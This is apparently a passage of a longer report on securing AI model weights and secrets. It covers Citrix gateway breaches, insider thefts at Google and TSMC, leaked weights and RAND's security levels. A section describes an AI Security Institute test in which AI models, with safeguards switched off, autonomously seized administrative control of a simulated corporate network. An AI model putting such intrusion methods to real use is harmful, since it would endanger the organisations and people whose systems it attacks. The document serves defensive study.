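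NSA replied that it had acted quickly in an emergency, that it was proud of its progress, and that no set of measures could remove the insider risk entirely. The auditors agreed with the last point but did not change their findings.

Years later, some NSA rooms still lacked proper two-person controls. Defense One (2019) reported that NSA's inspector general had found such gaps in data centres and equipment rooms. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022) lists the same failing among its significant unresolved findings, almost nine years after the disclosures, and lists an audit of removable media as still open. It does not give the number of sites involved. Public sources also reveal very little about how consistently NSA applies the two-person rule to administrators' commands, which matters more for administrators who work remotely and never enter the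 server room.

The latest public assessment covers the NSA's information security more broadly. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) states that an outside accounting firm made 13 findings and concluded that the agency's information security programme did not meet the federal definition of "effective" as of 31 May 2025. The firm attributed this to managers' failure to consistently implement and enforce existing security policies.

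## Break-ins through Citrix remote-access gateways, 2019 to 2026

The thieves at Los Alamos and NSA Hawaii already had permission to be in the building, and outsiders had no ordinary way to reach either classified network. A company whose staff work from home can't shut outsiders out so completely, because its employees have to connect over the internet through a gateway, and anyone else on the internet can try to get in through it too.

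Citrix, which helped create the thin-client market in the 1990s, sells a widely used line of gateways called NetScaler. NetScaler Gateway lets people reach their company's programs, desktops and files remotely, according to Help Net Security's *Critical NetScaler ADC, Gateway flaw may soon be exploited (CVE-2026-3055)*. Criminals and state hackers have repeatedly broken in through it.

### What a hijacked session gives an intruder

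When a company moves its work from desktops to central servers, a single gateway may stand between the internet and nearly all of the company's systems and data. Defenders then have one device to update and monitor instead of thousands. Attackers also have good reason to put a lot of effort into finding flaws in it, because one flaw in a popular gateway can let them into many companies.

After a user logs in, the gateway sends their browser a session cookie, a long string of characters that the browser sends back with every later request so the user doesn't have to log in again. Anyone else who sends the same string gets the same access. This is called session hijacking.

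At first, an intruder who hijacks a session has only the real user's access. Tenable's *CVE-2023-4966* notes that the session's value depends on the account's permissions. A clerk's session might give access to a word processor and one department's folders, while an administrator's might give access to almost everything.

But even the clerk's session runs on a server inside the company's network. From there the intruder can look for other machines, collect passwords and log in to them, which engineers call lateral movement. A single clerk's session may be enough to begin attacking the rest of the company's systems if the server can connect to all of them, but the intruder may get no further if the server can connect only to the few that the clerk needs.

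A thin-client design also does not necessarily slow down an intruder who can run programs on a central server. If the server has its own internet connection, the intruder can send files out directly instead of reading them off a screen. By contrast, Los Alamos expected a thief at one of its terminals to copy data no faster than a video camera could film it.

### Citrix Bleed

In late August 2023, attackers began using a NetScaler flaw that had no fix, according to *Citrix NetScaler ADC/Gateway* (2023), a guide from Mandiant, Google's security firm. Citrix disclosed the flaw on 10 October, so customers had no way to patch it for about six weeks.

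The fullest official account of the flaw nicknamed Citrix Bleed is *#StopRansomware* (2023), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued with the FBI and Australia's cyber security agency. The flaw let people who had not logged in read parts of a gateway's memory, which could include the session cookies of logged-in users.

Many of the affected companies used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. This did not stop the attackers, because the gateway makes both checks at login and issues the cookie afterwards, so someone with a stolen cookie can skip both. Mandiant warned that hijacked sessions might survive the update, so companies also had to end every open session and make users log in again.

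Companies were slow even to install the fix. The Record's *‘Citrix Bleed’ vulnerability targeted by nation-state and criminal hackers* reported that thousands of installations were still vulnerable on 2 November, more than three weeks after the fix was released. By 21 November CISA had warned over 300 organisations that they were exposed. Mandiant had found four groups trying to exploit the flaw, and the security researcher Kevin Beaumont said it gave them access to remote desktops "without generating any alerts or logs". Without those logs, a company would struggle to find out afterwards whether anyone had broken in.

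One victim was Boeing's parts and distribution business, which affiliates of the LockBit ransomware gang entered through Citrix Bleed. LockBit's ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the gang can demand payment. Boeing gave investigators details of the break-in, and CISA used them in the advisory. The advisory's list of traces includes tools for scanning a network and collecting passwords, along with ordinary remote-support programs of the kind a help desk uses. Those programs would have given the intruders a second way in that didn't depend on the gateway, so patching the gateway afterward would not have removed them.

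The advisory also says that the distribution business "maintains a separate environment" from the rest of Boeing. Separating environments can confine a break-in to one part of a company, but the advisory does not say whether the attackers tried to reach the rest of Boeing, so the case is weak evidence that separation works.

The Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the country's largest bank, may also have been breached through a Citrix gateway. Beaumont found that the bank had an unpatched NetScaler device around the time LockBit attacked it, but this doesn't prove that LockBit got in that way.

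### Change Healthcare

In 2024, criminals broke into Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth Group company that handles insurance claims and payments for much of the American health system. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Witty (2024), told a Senate committee in *Testimony of Andrew Witty* that on 12 February they used stolen login details to enter a Citrix portal that gave staff remote access to desktops. The portal did not have multi-factor authentication, so the criminals could get in without a software flaw. They moved through Change's systems, copied data out and set off ransomware nine days after their first login.

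Roll Call's *Change Healthcare lacked safeguards even as it gave security advice* (2024) reports that UnitedHealth already required multi-factor authentication across the company, and that Change's own experts had been urging the health care industry to improve its security two years earlier. Change had nevertheless left one entrance without multi-factor authentication. Los Alamos had similarly bought locking racks and then left racks inside its vaults unlocked. A central design depends on the organisation applying its rules to every entrance.

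Multi-factor authentication would probably have stopped these criminals, but it gave no protection against Citrix Bleed. In both cases, the intruders used one foothold to reach other machines. Witty said UnitedHealth cut its connections to Change's data centres on the day of the ransomware attack and that there was no evidence of any spread beyond Change. Within Change, the damage was so extensive that the company rebuilt its data centre network and replaced thousands of laptops.

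UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom, according to Southwick (2024). By late April, it had also advanced more than $6.5 billion to clinics and hospitals, because many of them could not get paid while Change's systems were down. Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Hack Put Data of One in Three Americans at Risk* reports an early estimate that the hack may have affected a third of Americans. UnitedHealth later raised its figure to about 190 million people, more than half the population.

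An ordinary office connection of 100 megabits per second, running without interruption, could carry nearly ten terabytes in those nine days. So the size of a leading AI model's weights would not have protected them on a network like Change's unless somebody had noticed the traffic or something had limited it.

### What a list of exploited flaws can show

CISA's public catalogue lists software flaws only when the agency has evidence that attackers have used them, as Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Warns of Six Exploited Flaws* explains. By December 2026 the catalogue contained at least 14 NetScaler flaws with identification numbers from 2019 onwards: one from 2019, three from 2020, one from 2022, four from 2023, three from 2025 and two from 2026. This total excludes Citrix's other products, such as its session-recording software, which had two entries in an August 2025 notice (CISA, 2025).

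CISA added the two newest entries in March and August 2026. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in Citrix NetScaler*, compared the March flaw to Citrix Bleed because it too let strangers read a device's memory. The March flaw affected only devices with a particular single sign-on setting, which researchers thought was probably very common. Citrix said the August flaw could crash a device. According to Help Net Security's *Previously patched Citrix NetScaler flaw exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-8452)* (2026), outside researchers then studied the fix and found that attackers could use the flaw to take control of the device without logging in.

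| NetScaler flaw | Fix published | Attacks began | Time federal agencies had to patch after listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citrix Bleed | 10 October 2023 | Late August 2023 | 3 weeks |
| CVE-2026-3055 | March 2026 | About 27 March 2026 | About 3 days |
| CVE-2026-8452 | 30 June 2026 | After 14 August 2026 | 3 days |

Citrix found both of the 2026 flaws itself and published fixes before any known attacks, so customers who updated promptly were much better protected than in 2023. But attackers can also study a published fix. The researchers who examined the June fix released working attack code on 14 August, and real attacks soon followed, putting customers who had delayed the update at risk.

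The count of fourteen exploited flaws doesn't show how often attackers broke in through Citrix gateways, because a flaw used against one company counts as much as one used against hundreds. TechRadar's *Critical Citrix NetScaler flaw gets official patch warning from CISA* reported about 30,000 NetScaler and 2,000 Gateway installations exposed to the internet in March 2026. Nobody has published how many of them attackers entered, or how often attackers break into similar companies that keep their files on desktops.

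The catalogue also doesn't show that ordinary desktops are safer. The August batch included flaws in Microsoft, Red Hat and Linux software. Companies that use ordinary laptops often need a gateway to connect them to the office network, and NetScaler does that job too. Some of the victims behind these 14 entries may have had no thin clients.

Attackers have found an exploitable flaw in Citrix gateways in most years since 2019, despite repeated fixes, and several of these flaws exposed sessions that users had opened legitimately. A company that keeps its most valuable files behind such a gateway should expect an attacker to get through eventually.

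### An attack for $168

Nearly all of that record dates from a time when a serious break-in took skilled people days or weeks. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test that suggests break-ins now require far less skilled work.

The institute had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with three separately administered parts, for office work, network management and research. Administrators had a dedicated workstation, the network protected its internal traffic, and automatic security software ran on the computers. Unlike earlier tests, this one contained no deliberate weakness for the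 models to find.

Each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no password for it. The institute told the model to gain administrative control of the research systems and gave it no further help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and the earlier GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

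Progress had been quick. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that until April, no model had completed the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company.

The conditions favoured the attackers. The institute had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the models from helping with cyberattacks. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. One Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off for technical reasons, the software lacked recent updates, and the network was smaller and simpler than a real company's.

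A setup error matters even more for the comparison with gateways. Zorz reports that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on the outside, so they skipped the stage at which a gateway would normally block an attacker. Zero Energy is good evidence of what an AI attacker can do behind a gateway, where the intruders at Boeing and Change did their damage, but much weaker evidence of whether it can get through one.

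*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, gives some reason for caution. It found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The model scored 52 per cent on evasion tasks, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, although it was clearly better at finding flaws and attacking networks. Zero Energy had no defenders, so the results there do not show how much difference a competent security team would have made. Monitoring for intruders may work better against these models than strengthening the barriers that keep them out, but one evaluation is weak evidence for that.

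Attackers have started using AI against real organisations. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that nobody had yet seen a rise in attacks to match the surge in software fixes. By late November, the NCSC was describing "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency said attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses faster, on a larger scale and at lower cost.

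This makes the older record a poor guide to how often break-ins will happen. Attackers used to ignore many companies because breaking in would have cost more than it earned, but a median cost of $168 makes small suppliers and neglected portals more worthwhile targets. AI also shortens the time a company can safely wait before installing a fix. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC now wants IT teams to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours.

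Defenders benefit too. The head of the NCSC said in November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). If makers find flaws faster than attackers do, gateways could eventually become safer. But customers would still have to install the fixes, and in 2023 thousands of them took more than three weeks to do so.

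The older record is a better guide to where break-ins start and what makes them worse. Attacks have become cheaper, but a gateway still has to face the internet, and an intruder still gains more when the network behind it is open. The lower cost probably matters least to the most capable states, which could already afford to spend millions on stealing a leading model. The bigger change is that more people can now afford to try.

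### Stealing the use of a model

An AI company's customers and staff connect through different systems, and a break-in has different consequences for each system. A thief with a customer's password, session cookie or secret key can use the model but can't steal the weights.

A stolen customer account is a worse starting point for lateral movement than a Citrix session, which provides a working desktop inside the company's network. A basic API account only lets the thief send and receive text. To reach the weights, the thief would also need a flaw in the front end or in the software that runs the model.

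The Citrix cases apply much more directly to staff remote access. An engineer's remote session can run programs on internal machines, as a session at Change Healthcare could. Whether someone using that session could reach the weights depends on what those machines can connect to and how fully the company separates its weight stores from its other networks.

A case from April 2026 shows theft of use despite a company's strong efforts to limit access. Anthropic had announced a restricted test release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at cyberattacks. SiliconANGLE (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, wrote that members of a private online forum got into the model on the day of the announcement, reportedly using the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) added that the group had guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's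 past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

The group had been using the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic said it was investigating and had seen no sign that the activity affected its own systems or went beyond the supplier's. These accounts all rest on Bloomberg's reporting, which drew on one unnamed person, documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. None suggests that anyone copied the weights.

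Because the weights were on central servers, Anthropic could still shut the group out. But the company was restricting Mythos because of what people might do with it, and someone planning a cyberattack would have needed only the access that this group had. Every supplier with a login adds a way in that the AI company does not fully control. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* blamed the practice of controlling access through suppliers' systems instead of technical barriers.

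There is also a market for stolen access to AI models. In its November warning, the NCSC named "illegal API resellers" as one reason that AI-assisted attacks had become cheaper. Some buyers use the models' answers directly, and others open fraudulent accounts to collect answers in bulk and train their own models on them.

The worst case for the weights is an outsider who gets in as a member of staff and finds an open network. Separating the systems that hold the weights makes this less likely but does not rule it out. Zero Energy's research systems had their own administrators and accounts, yet the two Astra models reached them in every completed run, although nobody was monitoring and a router error made the task easier.

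## Staff thefts at Google and TSMC, and the model weights that have leaked

A company that tries to keep strangers off its servers still has to give some staff access. Two criminal cases that reached judgment in 2026 concern staff who misused that access at companies with strict rules about confidential documents. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied files about the company's AI supercomputers to a personal account. At TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, engineers opened secret files so that a former colleague could photograph them.

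Neither case involved model weights. Some weights have leaked, but most of the best-known leaks came from outsiders who had received a copy from the developer.

### Nineteen months at Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to develop software for its AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, the job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware, the software that managed it, and the AI models it supported. Google limited the most sensitive documents to employees whose work related to them, including Ding.

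He uploaded documents to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024). Prosecutors first charged him over more than 500 files, then raised the figure to more than 1,000 in the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan*. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's final total as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages.

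Fewer than half of those pages were trade secrets. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* puts the number at more than 2,000. These pages described Google's own AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a network card that connects them. The Wire China, which followed the trial, reported that Ding's uploads also included 4,374 screenshots.

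Google had many of the usual defences. It monitored certain transfers of data out of its network, logged uploads to outside storage services, and used both software and human analysts to look for suspicious activity. But Ding's uploads went unnoticed for more than a year among the records that Google's staff generated. Google's security team testified that one program alone logged about six million uploads and downloads a day.

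Google nearly caught Ding in early December 2023, when it noticed that he had just uploaded 66 files to a second personal account. Some contained information about employees, and Google suspected he might be planning to leave and recruit colleagues. An investigator questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding said he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted all the confidential information he held, and the investigator closed the case. Ding was in China at the time, raising money for his own start-up, and still had the earlier files. Later that month he downloaded the trade secrets to his own computer.

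A tip exposed Ding around 29 December, when somebody told Google that he had presented himself as the start-up's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. Google suspended his access, reviewed his past network activity and found the earlier uploads, 19 months after they began. FBI agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

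Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence official, told The Wire China that Google's work on insider threats was "horrific". That seems harsh for missing one person's uploads among six million events a day, but it is a fairer criticism of how Google handled the December interview. By then Google had a named suspect, and it could have searched one employee's older records much more easily than everyone's. It did so three weeks later and quickly found the files.

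On 29 January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge left the theft convictions in place but threw out the espionage convictions, because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports that in September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

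It is unclear how much the theft harmed Google. Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. But prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the files to anyone, and an expert witness for the defence found it "very implausible" that somebody could rebuild the system from them.

Ding read many of the documents on Google's internal website, so they were already on central servers. However, his laptop could save what it displayed and send it to outside storage. A thin client with no disk would have prevented the local copy, but not the upload if Ding's session on the server could itself connect to a personal cloud account. To block the upload, Google would have needed to restrict where its computers could send data, both on desks and in data centres.

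Even then, Ding could have photographed his screen. At one photograph every ten seconds, the pace assumed earlier for Los Alamos, he would have needed about 39 hours for all 14,000 pages and less than seven for the 2,425 pages that prosecutors identified as trade secrets.

### A phone pointed at a laptop

Chen Li-ming was an engineer at TSMC before he took a marketing job at the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, which sells chip-making equipment to TSMC. According to prosecutors quoted by the Taipei Times (2026), he repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential information between the second half of 2023 and the first half of 2025 to help Tokyo Electron supply more of the equipment for TSMC's new 2-nanometre chip process. The information concerned etching, the step in which machines cut fine patterns into a chip's layers.

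Domino Theory, a news site that drew on the court's summary of the facts, describes two occasions on which Chen photographed a colleague's screen. In August 2023, Chen met Wu Ping-chun in a meeting room at TSMC's headquarters. Wu opened a file on his work laptop, and Chen photographed it with his phone. In May 2025, Chen went to the home of another engineer, Ko Yi-ping, who opened a file remotely on his laptop and let Chen photograph it.

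So the court's account confirms that someone used a phone to photograph secrets during a remote session, although that person no longer worked for TSMC. It also describes secrets being photographed on company premises. Starting in May 2024, a third engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, used a colleague's password to get into a company database and sent Chen Li-ming pictures of files about a still newer process.

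The remote connection at Ko's home worked as TSMC had designed it, letting Ko read a file he had permission to read. The secret was then copied onto a phone that TSMC did not control. An employer can ban phones from a guarded room and have someone watch the door, but it cannot easily do either in an employee's home.

Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court has used such a room to protect TSMC's secrets during a separate prosecution. TSMC told the court that it had strict controls on work computers that connect to its servers from outside. The court's *智慧財產及商業法院刑事裁定* (2026) lets the defendant and his lawyer read the confidential evidence only on the court's premises and equipment, and forbids them to photograph it or copy it by hand. This rule is closer to the vault at Los Alamos than to ordinary remote access, because it controls where people read the files as well as the machine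 they use.

TSMC eventually noticed something unusual and investigated. *台積電洩密案之營業秘密保護討論* (章, 2026), an article in a Taiwanese law journal, reports that the company complained to prosecutors on 8 July 2025 and that they charged Chen Li-ming, Wu and Ko on 27 August. The charges came almost two years after the photographs at headquarters.

On 27 April 2026 the court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison, Chen Wei-chieh to six, Wu to three and Ko to two. Ko received a shorter sentence because he had helped establish what happened. The Taipei Times reported that the court also fined Tokyo Electron NT$150 million (about US$4.8 million), suspended for three years, and that the ruling could be appealed. Monica Chen's *TSMC 2nm leak case results in NT$150M fine for TEL* (2026) reported the company's position that no confidential data had leaked. According to Newsday, the judge thought Chen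 Li-ming had acted mainly to "improve his personal work performance", so a company that screens its staff for foreign agents might well miss a case like this, in which a salesman asked old friends for help.

Staff at TSMC could steal design documents with a camera because engineers have to see the documents to use them. A company can keep model weights off every screen without stopping anyone's work, because engineers load, test and move a model by typing commands, and the numbers in the file would mean nothing to a person reading them. Even if the weights did appear on a screen, there would be far too many numbers to photograph. The plans for making a model are easier to steal this way, because engineers have to read them and they are short enough to photograph.

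### Knowledge that can't sit on one server

RAND calls such plans "algorithmic insights", meaning the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Its report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts the framework RAND published for weights two years earlier.

Algorithmic insights can be worth as much to a rival as the weights. Across language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. On that trend, a competitor who stole two years of improvements could train an equally good model with about an eighth of the computing it would otherwise need.

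A company can keep its model weights on guarded servers because they are a file. There may be many copies, but the company's engineers know what the file is and can list the machines that should have it. An improvement to a training method, however, might exist as a few lines of code on a developer's laptop, a page of documentation, a chat message, the results of an experiment, and the memory of everyone who attended a meeting about it. Moving the code to a central server leaves the rest where it was. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some insights can escape through "a brief conversation or an observed screen".

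They list 44 ways an attacker could obtain insights, compared with 38 in RAND's earlier list of ways to obtain model weights. The people they consulted thought spying through human contacts was highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Staff can also give insights away by accident, in a conference talk or a chat with a friend.

In August 2022 the chairman of a Chinese start-up that had offered Ding a job asked him to tell its engineers about a software library at Google. Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not, once a person had left the job. A court might disagree, but a thin client could not have stopped him from telling the engineers what he knew.

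Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of protection, each designed to withstand a more capable attacker:

- Levels 1 and 2 mostly consist of good ordinary practice, such as limiting documents to people who need them.
- Level 3 adds formal labels for secret information, a programme for detecting insiders, checks on suppliers, and networks divided into separate parts.
- Levels 4 and 5 call for isolated buildings, intensive vetting of staff, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Companies might need government help to achieve them.

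The main principle at every level is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up knowledge so that few people have all of it. This can conflict with central storage. Storing weights in a few places leaves fewer copies to guard, but putting documents on one internal website lets a single employee collect many of them, as Ding did at Google and Edward Snowden did at the NSA. A company can limit what each employee can open within a central system, though researchers then lose some of the benefit of reading each other's work.

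Ding's case shows the limits of compartmentalizing information. In his last days at Google, he tried to open a batch of internal documents, and the system denied him access to some of them. But he had already taken thousands of pages about the systems he worked on. Even under a stricter need-to-know rule, he would have had access to much of that material because he needed it for his job.

The framework is based on expert judgement and published research, so nobody yet knows how well its levels would perform. It also leaves companies to decide which insights deserve protection. A company could reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods if it thought thieves were more likely to want the weights. The reverse makes less sense, because someone who has the weights can work out some of the methods from them.

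### Three leaks of weights

Outsiders have obtained model weights without permission several times. In each of the three well-known cases, the company made a statement about what happened.

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta said some people had tried to get around its approval process, but defended sharing the models for research. It did not publicly name the source of the leak. The largest model had 65 billion weights, which at two bytes each take up 130 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a large thumb drive.

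In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "Miqu" to Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of models from the French company Mistral. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on social media that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked an older Mistral model. The copy was quantised, meaning its weights were stored with less precision to make the file smaller. It also carried a watermark, a hidden feature that helps a developer recognise its own model, but this did not prevent the leak.

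NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-generated stories and pictures, had the earliest leak of the three. It announced in October 2022 that an intruder had broken into its account on the code-hosting site GitHub and into other code repositories. The announcement mentioned software and source code, but the files people then shared online also included the weights of its image generator. NovelAI had built that model from Stable Diffusion, whose weights were already free to download.

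| Model | Source of the leaked copy | Would serving the model only from the developer's computers have prevented the leak? |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (2023) | Copies that Meta offered to outside researchers | Very probably |
| Miqu (2024) | A copy that Mistral gave to a customer | Very probably |
| NovelAI (2022) | A break-in at the company | No, because NovelAI already worked this way |

Meta and Mistral lost control of their weights by sending copies to others. If they had kept the weights and let people use the models through an API, the researchers and the customer would have had no weights to leak. But researchers who want to study how a model works, or retrain it, need more than its answers, and a business may want its own copy so that its data stays on its premises. Meta could have let researchers run experiments on its servers without downloading the weights, as scientists at Los Alamos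 worked on files they could not carry away, but it would then have had to pay for the computers and supervise the experiments.

The NovelAI case most closely resembles the situation of a company that keeps its best models to itself. Customers could only send requests and receive pictures, but the intruder bypassed that service and broke into the company's file storage. Thin clients for NovelAI's staff might have helped if the break-in had started on an employee's computer, but the announcement did not say how it started. They would not have stopped an intruder who used a weak password or a stolen key to enter the code store directly.

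These three cases leave out models that leaked shortly before their developers released them, as a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 reportedly did in July 2024. The developer of such a model loses control of it a day or so early. No leak of weights from a developer of leading closed models seems to have become public in 2025 or 2026. The closest case is the unauthorised use of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but the intruders apparently used the model without obtaining its weights.

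### No confirmed theft of a leading closed model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft of model weights. This is hard to reconcile with the NovelAI break-in unless the finding covers only leading models, which NovelAI's was not. That narrower claim still appears to be true in December 2026, since no company or government has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights.

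This silence is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. The public learned of all three leaks because someone posted the files online. An intelligence agency or rival company that had stolen a leading model would have good reason to use it secretly, and the developer would find nothing missing because its own copy would still be there.

The developer might also not notice for a long time. Google took 19 months and TSMC almost two years to catch people who were on their own payrolls or in their old colleagues' homes, though both companies had considerable resources and strong reasons to look. Google needed a tip, and it got one because Ding had advertised his experience at Google on stage. A more discreet thief might never have prompted a search. A company that discovered a theft might also keep it private, particularly while the police or an intelligence agency was investigating.

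The silence makes a widespread leak, or a large business built on a stolen model, less likely. If the weights of a leading model had reached many people, somebody would probably have posted or sold them, and users would probably have recognised the model, as they did with Miqu. A thief who wanted to offer a stolen model to many customers would also need a data centre full of chips and staff to run it, any of whom might talk. A single theft by a state that already has the hardware and can keep a secret is much harder to rule out.

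Outsiders could trust the lack of reported thefts more if developers showed that they would have noticed one. The size of the weights helps a developer only if someone measures how much data leaves the network and has the authority to stop a transfer.

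## RAND's security levels and where AI companies keep their weights

Limiting outbound data is one of many measures RAND recommended in its 2024 report on protecting model weights. The report also introduced five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which are now commonly used to describe how well an AI company is defended. The lower levels apply thin-client practices to weights. SL3 and above also address the threat from insiders with authorized access, a problem Los Alamos and the NSA never solved.

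RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from leading AI companies, six government specialists in information security and two specialists in insider threats. It looked for real attacks that had used each of the 38 methods in its catalogue. The experts then judged how likely each method was to work for five classes of attacker against an ordinary technology company with basic defences. They thought eight of the methods would probably work only for state hackers.

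The scores are rough averages of opinion. RAND warned that they might be too low, because the public never hears about most attacks by well-resourced states.

### What each level requires

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Where the weights may be | Who can reach them, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Mainly in cloud data centres, encrypted where possible | Relevant groups of staff, with a log of who opened what |
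| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | On servers only, never on laptops | The whole relevant development team, using hardware security keys |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | In a few central locations, on dedicated machines | A limited number of people, through interfaces that make copying hard |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers on routine operations | In physically separate installations | Simple, special-purpose hardware, with no phones or laptops nearby |
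| SL5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | On a network with no outside connection, or in tamper-proof devices that run the model but cannot release its weights | Supervised staff only |

SL2's ban on keeping weights on laptops is the thin-client rule applied to AI. RAND also wants the company to prevent stray copies or search for them regularly, since a researcher may have copied the weights to another server for convenience. Los Alamos had no comparable inventory of its classified files when GAO audited its network in 2009. RAND considers central storage critical because many other controls depend on it. A company can't restrict or monitor access to a copy it doesn't know about.

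SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company could therefore remove every weight file from its employees' computers, meet the SL2 benchmark, and still have little protection against its own engineers.

SL3 tackles the insider problem mainly by changing what an engineer can do with the weights. Anyone who can read the file directly can copy it, so RAND would let staff work with it in one of three restricted ways:

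- They can call a small set of functions that the security team has checked. A researcher who is retraining the model, for example, can send in data and get back the results of the calculation without ever receiving the weights.
- They can run any code they like on a server that holds the weights, but the server caps how much it sends back.
- They can work freely in a guarded room on an isolated network, with nothing that stores data going in or out.

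The guarded room closely resembles the vault at Los Alamos, and the capped server resembles its "glove box" terminals. The checked functions are stricter than a normal thin client, because a researcher can retrain a model without seeing any of its weights. The security team has to check these functions carefully, because one that returns a single weight looks harmless, but somebody could use it to copy the model by calling it billions of times.

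RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the capped server, at most 50 use the isolated room, and at most 20 copy the weights. Several people, including a senior executive, would have to approve each full copy. At least two people would have to approve any change to sensitive code.

These rules would make research harder. RAND acknowledges that many existing tools, including popular software for finding faults in models and studying how they work inside, fail the SL3 test because they need full access to the weights. A company would have to rebuild those tools or send researchers to the isolated room.

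SL4 is designed for attackers who can defeat software, so hardware has to enforce the most important limits. It also goes beyond the two-person rule in Douglas's plan at Los Alamos, under which a thief would need an accomplice to reach the servers. At SL4, even two people together need further approval. Changes to the code that handles the weights must wait at least 24 hours, so that someone who has taken over two employees' computers can't propose a change and approve it overnight.

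The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some insisted that a company must cut the number of people who can access the weights to the low tens, but others considered this unnecessary or unworkable. The caps of 100, 50 and 20 are therefore best read as a compromise. Nobody has shown that a company with 100 such users is safe or that one with 200 isn't. RAND describes the levels as a guide for security teams rather than a formal standard.

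### Many copies in many places

RAND considered five settings that may each need their own copies of the weights: training, research, use inside the company, the public API, and installations that a customer runs independently.

The public API alone can involve several companies. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lists four routes to its main models: its own service, Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes much the same arrangement several months later. The weights are not always held by the company that sells access, because a cloud company can sell a service that runs on another company's machines. Developers do not usually publish how many copies of the weights they have or where they keep them.

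Copies used for inference are also more exposed than those used in training. *CloakLM* points out that the weights change constantly during training, but the finished version stays in memory on rented machines for long periods. The AI company controls the software on those machines, but the cloud company owns the hardware and decides who enters the building.

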